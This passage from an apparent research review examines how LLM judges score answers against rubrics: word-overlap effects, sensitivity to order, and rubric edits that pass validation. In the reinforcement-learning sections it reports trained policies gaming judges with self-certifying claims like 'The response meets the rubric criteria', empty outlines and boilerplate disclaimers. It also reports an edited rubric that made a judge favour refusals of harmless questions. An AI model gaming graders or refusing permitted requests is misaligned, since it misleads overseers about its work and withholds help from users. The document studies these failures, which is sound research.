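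In a smaller part of ComplexEval, five judges scored creative writing and role-play that had been edited to exploit gaps in the rubrics. The result was partly null. In creative writing, between 15% and 29% of edited pieces gained at least half a point, compared with 4% to 19% of unedited pieces that the judges scored again. In role-play, where the rubric deducts points for specific faults, the edits made almost no difference to the scores from the three non-reasoning models. But the proportion of role-play dialogues with a large gain roughly doubled for both reasoning models, from 15% to 30% for QwQ-32B and from 13% to 25% for DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues are therefore too generous when they call the effect in role-play negligible and credit the more precise rubric.

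### Answers with the required content removed

Another way to separate words from substance is to remove the substance from an answer that has both. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) did roughly this with 1,000 responses from a model in training, each of which a judge had credited with meeting a criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each response. One omitted all the information or actions the criterion required and kept the generic statements. The other, a control, omitted generic statements and kept the required content.

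Two judges then graded the originals and both edited versions. The table shows how often a judge that credited the original still credited the edited response.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The control, which deleted material irrelevant to the criterion, shows that some verdicts change after any edit. Deleting everything the criterion required changed GPT-4o-mini's verdicts only about 11 percentage points more often than the control did. GPT-5.4-mini did better, with a difference of about 25 points, but still gave credit to most responses that no longer contained the required content.

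Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit". In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and a criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

That example looks more like topic-checking than word matching, since "regions" and "location" are different words. Fan and Yoon did not measure word overlap between the emptied responses and the criteria, so their test covers a broader failure that may include overlap inflation. Generic statements about a criterion's subject will often repeat some of its terms, but a judge could credit them even if they shared no words with the criterion.

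The percentages may also overstate how often the judge still gave credit after the required content was removed. The original responses came from a model in training, and the judge had presumably credited some that never contained that content. Those responses had nothing to delete, so unchanged verdicts on them are still errors but don't show how the judge responds to a deletion. GPT-5.5 may also have missed some of the content it was supposed to remove.

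A single case shows how hard it is to attribute such errors to wording. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes an ethics question about a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. One rubric item offers a model sentence, "The child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden". The response contains all six content words of that sentence, counting inflected forms, but concludes that overriding the refusal can be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96.

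This could be an extreme case of overlap inflation, but there are two good reasons to doubt it. GPT-4o-mini rated the response against the whole rubric, so other parts of the response may have raised the score. And nearly any answer to that question would mention a child, a refusal and bone marrow.

Liu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini is simply more lenient, and their other example supports this explanation. A physiology answer left out "Migrating Motor Complex", a term the rubric required by name, but GPT-4o-mini still gave it 4.00, compared with 2.63 from DeepSeek. A judge that depended on matching words should have lowered the score for the missing term. Across four training runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of cases where the two judges strongly disagreed.

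### Rubrics and answers in different languages

A good translation changes nearly all the words in a text but little of its meaning, so it can remove almost all of an answer's overlap with the rubric without changing the answer's quality. HealthBench's rubrics are all in English, but some of its patients write in other languages. In exploratory checks, Liu and colleagues found that English answers to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish answers, and that translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the average score of the Spanish answers. They give no figures for either result, but they restricted their HealthBench evaluation to English prompts because of this problem.

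The English answers may have scored higher because they were better. Language models often write better in English, and a small model like the one Liu and colleagues trained may convey more medical knowledge in English than in Spanish. Still, a patient who writes in Spanish may not be able to read an English reply, so one might expect the English answers to lose some points.

The effect of translating the rubrics is harder to explain by answer quality, because the comparison is between scores for Spanish answers under two versions of the same criteria. Shared words are one possible cause. The judge may also be worse at applying a criterion to an answer in a different language, and so miss substance that is there. If so, it scored Spanish answers too low with the English rubric, and translation corrected those scores rather than inflating them. The translated criteria may also have been looser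 than the originals, or the judge may be more lenient in Spanish.

Grading English answers against the Spanish rubrics would help separate these explanations. The English answers should score higher too if the translated rubrics were looser or the judge more lenient with them, but lower if a shared language is what matters. If they did score lower, it would still be hard to tell whether shared words or easier comprehension was responsible. In the search experiments, a query in Thai or Russian raised scores about as much as one in English, which is a reason to doubt that judges need exact matches.

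Liu and colleagues cite a related problem in Japanese, but it seems to have a different main cause. In *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark*, Hisada and colleagues (2025) checked which of HealthBench's 5,000 scenarios would work in Japan. They judged most of them directly applicable. Others were medically sound but contained details that do not fit Japan, and some could not be used because they depended on foreign medical or insurance systems. A good Japanese answer may lose points on such items because its advice is correct in Japan, while the criterion expects advice that is correct elsewhere. Translating the rubric would make it share more words with the answer, but the criterion would still be wrong for the patient.

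## Experiments that change the rubric and keep the answer

An experimenter can change the overlap in wording between a rubric and an answer by editing only the rubric. This keeps the answer's quality fixed, whereas the edits in the insertion and deletion experiments might also make the answer better or worse. However, rewording the rubric may also change its criteria.

Two kinds of edit to a criterion can help show whether a judge scores an answer's substance or its shared wording with the rubric. A paraphrase changes the criterion's words but keeps its meaning, so a judge that scored only substance would give the same score. A reversal changes the meaning but keeps most of the words. For example, "mentions the limits of the evidence" might become "does not mention the limits of the evidence", which has the same content words and therefore the same overlap with any answer. A judge that applies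 the criterion should reverse its verdict, while a judge that relies on shared words should keep it.

### Verdicts predicted from the criterion alone

Bagaria and colleagues trained classifiers on the text of the criterion alone, and the classifiers did well above chance. On HealthBench, the judge graded answers from four small models, and the researchers trained one classifier for each model, using about 43,000 criteria and holding back a fifth for testing.

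Plain accuracy is misleading here because the judge gave one verdict far more often than the other. For answers from Gemma, always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 89.4% of the time, while the classifier was right 82.6% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on "met" and "not met" criteria, so always guessing the same verdict scores 0.50. The classifiers' balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88.

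The paper treats this as a sign that the rubric's wording influences verdicts independently of the answer. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A small model will usually meet "advises the patient to see a doctor" and usually miss "gives the correct starting dose and names the guideline it comes from".

Bagaria and colleagues think this kind of confounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because the classifier never sees the answer. This is a weak argument because a criterion's difficulty is often clear from its text. A better check would be to train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts. If those were equally predictable, predictability would not be evidence of a fault in the judge.

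They also claim that the signal is not just keywords, but their appendix reports clear differences in word frequency. "Fail", "pass" and "not" appeared more often in criteria that the judge marked as not met, while affirmative verbs were typical of those it marked as met. A simple classifier that used only weighted word counts also did better than always guessing the same label. Individual words therefore account for some of the signal, though the larger classifier may have learned more than that. The criteria marked as not met were also longer on average, which fits the difficulty explanation, because longer criteria probably have more requirements.

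In any case, these are words in the criterion, whether or not the answer contains them. The classifier results say nothing direct about overlap.

### Reversing the answer or the criterion

The paired experiments avoid the problem of difficulty. When the researchers reversed the answer, the judge changed its verdict correctly in 37.7% of pairs, changed it in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and kept it in 44.4%. (The paper's text gives 39.6% for the last figure, but its counts add up to 44.4%.) Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so the judge responded to the substance of the answers, but only slightly. The counts imply that it passed about 59% of the answers written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it.

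The paper also breaks down the verdicts that stayed the same in the experiment that reversed the criterion. About 1,000 answers came from each of two models.

| Verdicts on the criterion and its reversal | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

Overlap inflation would produce errors in the second row, because an answer that earned credit by sharing words with the criterion would share nearly all the same words with the reversal and should keep the credit. The judge almost never gave credit under both versions. Most of its unchanged verdicts denied credit both times, as one would expect from a judge that rejects nearly everything.

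This is limited evidence against a strong overlap effect in this judge. A judge that relied on shared words would also answer "not met" twice if the answers contained few of the criterion's words, and nobody measured how many they contained.

Some of the double rejections may be correct. If the original criterion is "recommends a statin" and the reversal is "recommends against a statin", an answer that never mentions statins fails both. Mistral-7B wrote the reversals and the researchers checked them by hand, but checking that the meaning was reversed would not necessarily catch this problem, so the low rates of change probably make the judge look worse than it was.

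The paper tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters, so it gives little reason to believe its claim that the findings do not come from a limit on the model's capacity.

### How much a detailed rubric adds

Stronger models may also depend less on the rubric than you would expect from its length. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared judges that received different amounts of instruction, using eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria, such as fluency, empathy and logical correctness.

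With a generic prompt, the researchers asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. The next prompt added the name of a criterion, and the fullest added its definition and a description of each score. The researchers also tried perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model and needs no prompt. The table shows the average correlation with human ratings.

| Model | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric | Perplexity |
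|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

Naming the criterion gave GPT-4 Turbo nearly all of its gain, and the rest of the rubric added 0.001. The two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained more from the full rubric, while Phi-3 did worse with it. For Mistral, perplexity matched human judgments better than any prompt did. Some of the agreement with human judgments that people credit to a rubric may therefore come from a general preference for fluent, familiar text.

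The averages combine results that differ widely between criteria. A full rubric raised the correlation for harmlessness from 0.749 to 0.928, but lowered it for insightfulness from 0.444 to 0.339. Criteria for engagement gained the most as a group, perhaps because a word like "surprise" doesn't specify what a judge should look for.

GPT-4 Turbo may still have used the full rubric, because two sets of scores can agree equally well with human ratings and differ on many individual answers. The criteria were also general ones that a model could apply from their names alone, which isn't possible with a HealthBench criterion written for one patient's question. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow detailed instructions more closely.

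The study provides even less evidence about the effect of overlap in wording between rubric and answer. One of its rubrics describes the lowest score for logic as "The story is full of absurd things", and few stories would contain those words. Adding a rubric like this to the prompt therefore creates almost no overlap.

### Separate criteria and a shared effect on the score

Even a judge that uses its rubric may not keep the criteria apart. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for separate criteria in 25 models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The models had up to about 10 billion parameters, and all were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. The models graded essays and short answers from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan.

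The researchers took 26 good responses and had a language model damage each one on a single criterion at a time, for example by adding grammatical errors. Two trained graders correctly identified the damaged criterion in all 104 versions. For each criterion, the average difference between the activations for the intact and damaged texts gave a "direction". The researchers then added a direction to the activations while the model graded a damaged text, and measured the change in its expected score:

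expected score = Σ d × p(d)

where d is each possible score and p(d) is the probability the model gives it.

If the judge model had a separate control for grammar, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of a text with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction would. The matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more, or 1.74% of its effect. The directions for five of the six criteria raised the score, but they were nearly interchangeable. The result was similar for the seven models that agreed best with human raters.

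Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may merge criteria that are separate in the test, or may reproduce a halo effect in human ratings. They cannot tell which, because their human ratings cover only overall quality. The result is also weaker because the models gave just one overall score. Better vocabulary should raise an overall score even when the grammar is poor, so it is reasonable for the criteria to be somewhat interchangeable. Separate scores for each criterion would have been a stricter check.

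A shared control would make a halo effect from borrowed vocabulary more plausible, since anything that activated it could raise the whole score. But this experiment changed only the model's activations, not the rubric or the answer, so it cannot show whether rubric vocabulary activates the shared control.

### The same words in a different order

In other experiments, judges were quite sensitive to the rubric, including to changes that should not matter. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, reordered rubrics without rewording them. This left the meaning and the overlap with the answer unchanged, so a careful judge's scores should have stayed the same.

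They tested six open-weight judges and first varied the order of the score descriptions. Each score appeared in each of the five positions equally often, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B was biased toward the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias.

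In 58 of 60 tests where one prompt listed several criteria, a criterion's score also depended significantly on its place in the list. The gap between its scores in the best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80.

Averaging a judge's scores over many orders of the score descriptions, instead of using one fixed order, changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only reflect ties. With one fixed order, a judge returns nearly the same whole number each time, so several answers can tie for first place until averaging separates them.

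Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the order of the score descriptions and, in a separate test, replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o's correlation with reference scores changed by at most about 0.03. Qwen3-8B was less stable. On one set of 320 answers, putting the descriptions in random order lowered its correlation from 0.66 to 0.51. Some changes improved agreement, so the conventional layout is not always the best.

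A 0.3-point change in score after a rubric is paraphrased could easily be the kind of instability that reordering alone produces. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to show that scores rose when the new words matched the answer and fell when they did not.

### Edits that pass validation

Changes to what a rubric rewards can have larger effects. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied rubric edits that preserve a judge's performance on a benchmark but worsen it on other material. They call this rubric-induced preference drift. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026), an abstract listed by ICLR, describes the same effect.

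Developers commonly validate a rubric by giving the judge pairs of answers that people have already compared. If the judge agrees with people at least as often as before, the edit passes, and the developers use the new rubric on a target domain where they have not checked it. Let A(R, D) be the share of pairs in dataset D on which a judge with rubric R agrees with the human choice. Replacing R with R′ causes drift if

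A(R′, benchmark) ≥ A(R, benchmark) − ε

A(R′, target) < A(R, target) − τ

where ε is the small loss that validation tolerates and τ is the loss that counts as drift.

The next table shows how well one judge, Qwen3-14B, agreed with human choices on four target datasets. The middle column is for a rubric that the researchers tuned only to do well on the benchmark. The last column is for a rubric that they chose because it lowered agreement on the target while still passing validation.

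| Target dataset | Original rubric | Tuned on benchmark only | Chosen to cause drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, "Real" | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, "Creative" | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

Both papers report the largest fall, 27.9 points, from 82.6% to 54.7%. That left the judge not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers were looking for harmful edits, which the ICLR abstract doesn't mention, so the fall shows how much damage validation can miss rather than how much a typical edit does. Tuning on the benchmark alone improved agreement on that dataset and lowered it by about 1 to 5 points on the others.

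In blind comparisons, both human and language-model evaluators tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. In one example, an edited helpfulness rubric favoured shorter answers, and the judge switched from a fuller answer to a minimal one. In another, an edited harmlessness rubric treated not engaging with a request as the safest course, so the judge favoured refusals and short replies even to harmless questions.

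Ding and colleagues describe edits like these as preserving the criterion, but this is only loosely true, because a rubric that rewards short answers sets a different standard from one that does not. The judge seems to have followed its new instructions. The harmful harmlessness rubric also lowered agreement on RMB for two judges that were not used to choose it, from 82.2% to 60.5% for Gemma-3-27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that the drop came mostly from the rubric's content rather than a quirk of one model.

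Nobody measured the overlap in wording between answers and rubric in these experiments either. In the examples, though, the shift was towards shorter answers, whereas a judge that rewarded shared vocabulary would be more likely to favour longer ones, which have more room for the rubric's words.

### Can a judge neglect the rubric and still reward its words?

Overlap inflation can occur only if the rubric's words affect the score. If a judge gives an answer almost the same score whatever the rubric contains, shared words can add very few points. The small judge that rejected most criteria along with their reversals may behave almost this way. Such a judge could still favour answers with impressive words such as "rigorous", but it would do so even without a rubric.

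A judge whose scores change with the rubric's order or wording is more vulnerable to inflated scores, because it responds to more than the text's meaning. It may be responding to vocabulary shared by the rubric and the answer, but sensitivity to order or wording isn't enough to establish that. Reordering the rubric doesn't change this overlap, so overlap cannot have caused the score shifts that Xu and colleagues found.

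The evidence that judges neglect rubrics and the evidence that they are sensitive to them come mostly from different judges doing different tasks, so the two need not conflict. A single judge could also show both, by responding to a rubric's layout while applying its criteria poorly. None of the experiments changed overlap on its own.

| Study | Change | Meaning of the rubric | Overlap with the answer |
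|---|---|---|---|
| Bagaria and colleagues | Criterion reversed | Reversed | Probably almost unchanged |
| Murugadoss and colleagues | Definition and score descriptions added | More specific | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues | Model's activations altered | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Xu and colleagues | Order changed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Li, Dou and colleagues | Order or score labels changed | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |
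| Ding and colleagues | Preferences within the criteria changed | Changed | Not measured |

None of these experiments compares two rubrics with the same meaning, only one of which uses the answer's words. The Spanish translation of HealthBench's rubrics came closer to this than any experiment in the table, but it also changed the language in which the judge applied the criteria.

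## Observations of models trained on a rubric or sharing its author

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which words or criteria to change. When developers train a model on rubric scores, training reinforces whatever features raise the score. If judges give credit for wording borrowed from the rubric, trained models should come to use more of it. Researchers have found that trained models can raise their scores without meeting more criteria, in one case by describing an answer instead of giving it. They have not counted the rubric words in these responses, so most of this evidence concerns effects related to overlap inflation, not overlap inflation itself.

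### How rubric scores become a reward

Reinforcement learning changes a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. The main studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant, which repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. The judge decides whether each response meets each criterion.
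3. A program combines these verdicts into one reward per response.
4. The training algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

For the third step, Mahmoud and colleagues use a weighted sum:

R = [ Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g) ] ÷ Σ |w|

w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge marks the response as meeting the criterion and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe desirable qualities. The second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, so a response earns those points by avoiding the faults. R lies between 0 and 1.

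A single wrong verdict can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose a rubric has five criteria with weights of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. Three responses deserve 0.5 each, and a fourth deserves 0.3 because it meets only the criterion worth 1 and one of those worth 2. The average is 0.45, so training should make the fourth response less likely. If the judge wrongly credits it with the criterion worth 3, its reward rises to 0.6 and the average to 0.525. The worst response is now the only one above average, and training makes it more likely.

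If a policy occasionally produces a feature that the judge over-credits, each round of training can make that feature more common, even if the policy has no access to the rubric or information about the judge. Real improvement may also be harder to produce than the over-credited feature. A small model may be unable to supply the medical fact that a criterion requires, but it can easily write a sentence that sounds as though it contains the fact.

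When Fan and Yoon trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts, the reward from the training judge went up while scores from a panel of three stronger judges went down. This happened with both GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the training judge.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, the policy received only the user's question, so it could not copy the wording of a particular criterion. It could still learn phrases that suit thousands of rubrics, such as advice to consult a doctor, and repeat words from the question that were likely to appear in the rubric.

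### Training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They did each run once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference. On responses the model wrote before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects, but it costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak judges.

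To find out how much of the policy's progress was real, the researchers tested it every 25 training steps on 300 prompts per subject. They called a criterion "newly credited" if the training judge had rejected it at the previous test and accepted it at the current one. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

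The rate is 0 if every new credit has the support of at least one panel member, and 1 if the whole panel rejects every new credit.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most of the new credit was for criteria that all three panel members judged unmet. Repeating the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced a similar increase of about 25 percentage points.

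The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't making more false gains, because once it has learned most of what it can, few real gains remain and false ones make up a larger share of the new credits. Scores on HealthBench, which the policy had not trained on, are better evidence that its responses got worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper says that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but these scores imply about 20%.) With GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 0.316 by step 450.

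The rates for GPT-OSS-120B may overstate its errors. On a separate set of responses graded by human experts, it matched the experts almost as well as the panel's unanimous verdict did (80.2 versus 80.5 on a 100-point accuracy measure in medicine). Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, so its higher rates are harder to explain by panel error.

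*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests leaving out criteria at random during training as a remedy. It also tracks an "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects. This fraction doesn't depend on which credits are new, so a shortage of real gains would not raise it by itself.

### Which of these errors could involve shared words

Mahmoud and colleagues' breakdown of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases shows where word overlap could have contributed, though they did not measure it. The last column of the table is an inference from their definitions, and two of the smaller percentages come from subtracting subtypes from totals.

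| The judge's mistake | Share of cases | Could shared words contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted one required part and ignored another | 32.9% | Yes, if the response repeats part of the criterion |
| Checked only for the broad topic | 21.1% | Yes |
| Inferred a claim that the response never made | 17.9% | Possibly |
| Accepted a claim without the required reason or qualification | 16.6% | Yes, if the claim uses the criterion's words |
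| Accepted a related but different concept | 8.3% | Less likely, since the words usually differ |
| Accepted fewer items than required | 3.1% | Possibly |

The rows marked "yes" add up to about 71%, but this is not an estimate of how common overlap inflation is. A response that meets half of a criterion will naturally contain some of its words, and the judge may simply have overlooked the other half.

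The sorting method also removed the evidence that would help settle the question. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to describe each mistake in one sentence, leaving out the topic and all specific content, and a smaller model then classified the sentences. This is sensible for comparing medicine with science, but the descriptions cannot show whether a response used the criterion's words.

The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. If the policy had learned that naming a topic was an especially easy way to earn credit, the share of topic-only mistakes should have grown. It didn't, which is mild evidence that these policies did not mainly learn to exploit the rubric's wording.

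### When the judge follows the rubric and the response gets worse

Using a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to train the medical policy did not solve the whole problem. The three-model panel compared the policy's final responses with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

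The comparison without the rubric included ratings from 1 to 7. Training raised the average rating for completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered the averages for factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and for conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

However, the prompt for these judges told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, accurate response. That standard is reasonable, but it counts against the kind of response that training produced. A more neutral prompt might have given a smaller majority for the untrained model.

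Mahmoud and colleagues trace the disagreement to the rubrics' emphasis on presence criteria, which carried 90.2% of the weight. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The table shows how often responses met each kind of criterion before and after training.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
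| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No errors or other faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Safety disclaimers improved the most. A policy can add one to almost any medical answer in nearly the same words, without knowing the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as earning points with boilerplate and no real safety reasoning. One criterion is that the response "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action", and a response that copies those words meets it. If the advice adds nothing for that patient, the higher score is overlap inflation caused by the rubric, not the judge.

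Criteria that ask for a specific claim, such as "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy", are different because a response that repeats their words has made the claim and deserves the credit. Such criteria carry about half the weight in these rubrics, so a high count of shared words would often indicate a correct answer.

The link between presence criteria and worse responses is only a correlation. On HealthBench, where presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the main dataset. The smaller drop fits the explanation that presence criteria make responses worse, but the policy had also not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect.

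*CARE* (2026) distinguishes two faults in a rubric that training can exploit. A criterion may contain a loophole, or the rubric may have no criterion for a new kind of bad response. The disclaimer exploits a loophole, while the growing length and errors mostly reflect missing criteria. Only a loophole in a criterion's wording is likely to produce overlap inflation.

### Responses that certify themselves

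Some models learn during training to add claims of success, aimed at the judge, to their responses. He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe this in *AdvancedIF*, where they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Early versions added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", and the judge gave them undeserved rewards.

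The researchers then trained a better judge on human verdicts and added two criteria to every rubric. The first was that the response be clean, without odd additions "such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the second was that it be complete, with its last sentence intact. They report that these changes fully solved the problem in their experiments. When they removed the two criteria, the policy again tended to produce self-praise or overlong responses. This evidence is qualitative, because they don't report how often self-praise occurred with or without the criteria.

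The rules may have worked partly because of how the reward was calculated. A response received a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so it lost the entire reward whenever the judge detected self-praise. With a weighted sum, it would lose only that criterion's share, and self-praise might still raise the total if it gained credit on other criteria.

These remarks share few words with the rubric. A rubric in *AdvancedIF* might require five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, and "all instructions are followed" repeats none of that wording. Like the flattering sentence that Alaofi and colleagues added to irrelevant passages, the remark claims success in general terms, and the judge accepts the claim. Accepting such claims is a separate weakness from giving credit for shared words, although one response can exploit both.

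Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *OPD Before RL*. They trained small models to answer science questions and compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. In both, a larger teacher model had access to the rubric.

- In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher wrote complete answers that would score well, and the student learned to reproduce them.
- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers. At each word or part of a word, it learned to match the teacher's probabilities for what should come next.

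Both students then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B. After 600 steps, the researchers searched the responses for mentions of the rubric and for claims about their own correctness, structure or length. They had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, this time telling it not to give credit for such claims alone.

| Preparation | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
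|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each possible state of a physical system. The fine-tuned model wrote that it first presented the count, then the partition function, and then derived the distribution. It added that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks, while the other model, which supplied actual formulas, scored 0.648.

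This response looks more like a case of overlap inflation than the self-praise in *AdvancedIF* does. It names the parts of the required derivation, such as the partition function, and a rubric for this task very probably names them too. But it also claims to meet the task's requirements, so either feature could explain the high score. The researchers searched for self-description but not for words from each task's rubric, and the new instruction may have made the judge stricter about both.

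The second row of the table is a weaker control than it seems. Regrading 1.7% of responses could hardly change the average, so the small drop doesn't show that the stricter instruction avoids lowering the scores of good answers. Some of the fall from 0.830 to 0.404 may have happened because the judge became too harsh.

The paper's main results are also less alarming. GPT-4o-mini, under a stricter prompt that required supporting quotations, gave supervised fine-tuned models 0.682 or 0.815 on the same dataset, depending on their size. The failure may have been severe only in some runs or late in training, or GPT-4o-mini may still have given undeserved credit.

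Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned student learned to claim compliance from its teacher. The teacher was instructed to maximize the score without mentioning the rubric, but its answers may have contained claims of compliance alongside real content. The student could have learned both, and reinforcement learning could then have strengthened the habit whenever the judge wrongly counted such claims as evidence that a criterion was met. In a separate run without the explicit instruction to maximize the score, the model instead learned to write outlines of answers, which also earned credit without the required content.

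### Overlap that nobody intended

A response can share a rubric's wording even if nobody tried to exploit the rubric and the model didn't learn to do so in training. One cause is how developers now produce rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing them on expert knowledge, ideally from human experts "or their high-quality proxies". RubricHub, which supplied the rubrics for Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, generates them automatically from reference responses. If a language model wrote a reference response, the rubric may include phrases that model often uses and points it tends to make. A new response from the same model would then tend to match the rubric more closely than an equally good response from another model.

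A developer may also use one model for all three roles. He et al. fine-tuned one copy of Llama 4 Maverick to write the training rubrics and another to act as the judge, and used the same model as the starting point for the policy. They had good safeguards. People wrote the examples used to train the rubric writer and the judge, and the final results were measured with a different judge, o3-mini, and human-written rubrics on the team's own benchmark. The trained model's score on that benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, so it had not merely learned to satisfy Llama-written criteria.

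*RubricArmor* (2026) assumes that model-written rubrics are vulnerable and looks for their defects before training by generating responses that satisfy the rubric but fail the task. These defects could be harder to notice in ordinary use when the same model writes both the rubric and the response, because a response that leaves out the same things as the rubric would lose no points for them. This would inflate scores even if the rubric and response shared no vocabulary.

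Training can also expose a model to the rubric that a judge will later use. The supervised fine-tuning in *OPD Before RL* did this indirectly, since the student learned from answers written with access to the rubric. In a related method, *RuACT* (2026) gives a teacher up to three criteria that every sampled answer has failed, labelled as things to require or avoid, and the teacher then guides the student. Constitutional AI trains a model using a written set of principles, so the model might already have learned their phrases if a judge later used them as its rubric. These methods could plausibly make training overlap with the judge's rubric, but the studies don't measure how much.

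When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric's criteria in the untrained policy's prompt, its average score from the unanimous panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. Training without the rubric in the prompt never brought the policy near those scores. Much of this gain may be genuine, because a criterion that states a fact gives the policy that fact. Even so, scores for a model that has seen the rubric are not comparable with scores for one that hasn't.

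A rubric written by one model family is a particular concern for rankings, because the extra overlap may go mostly to that family's responses.

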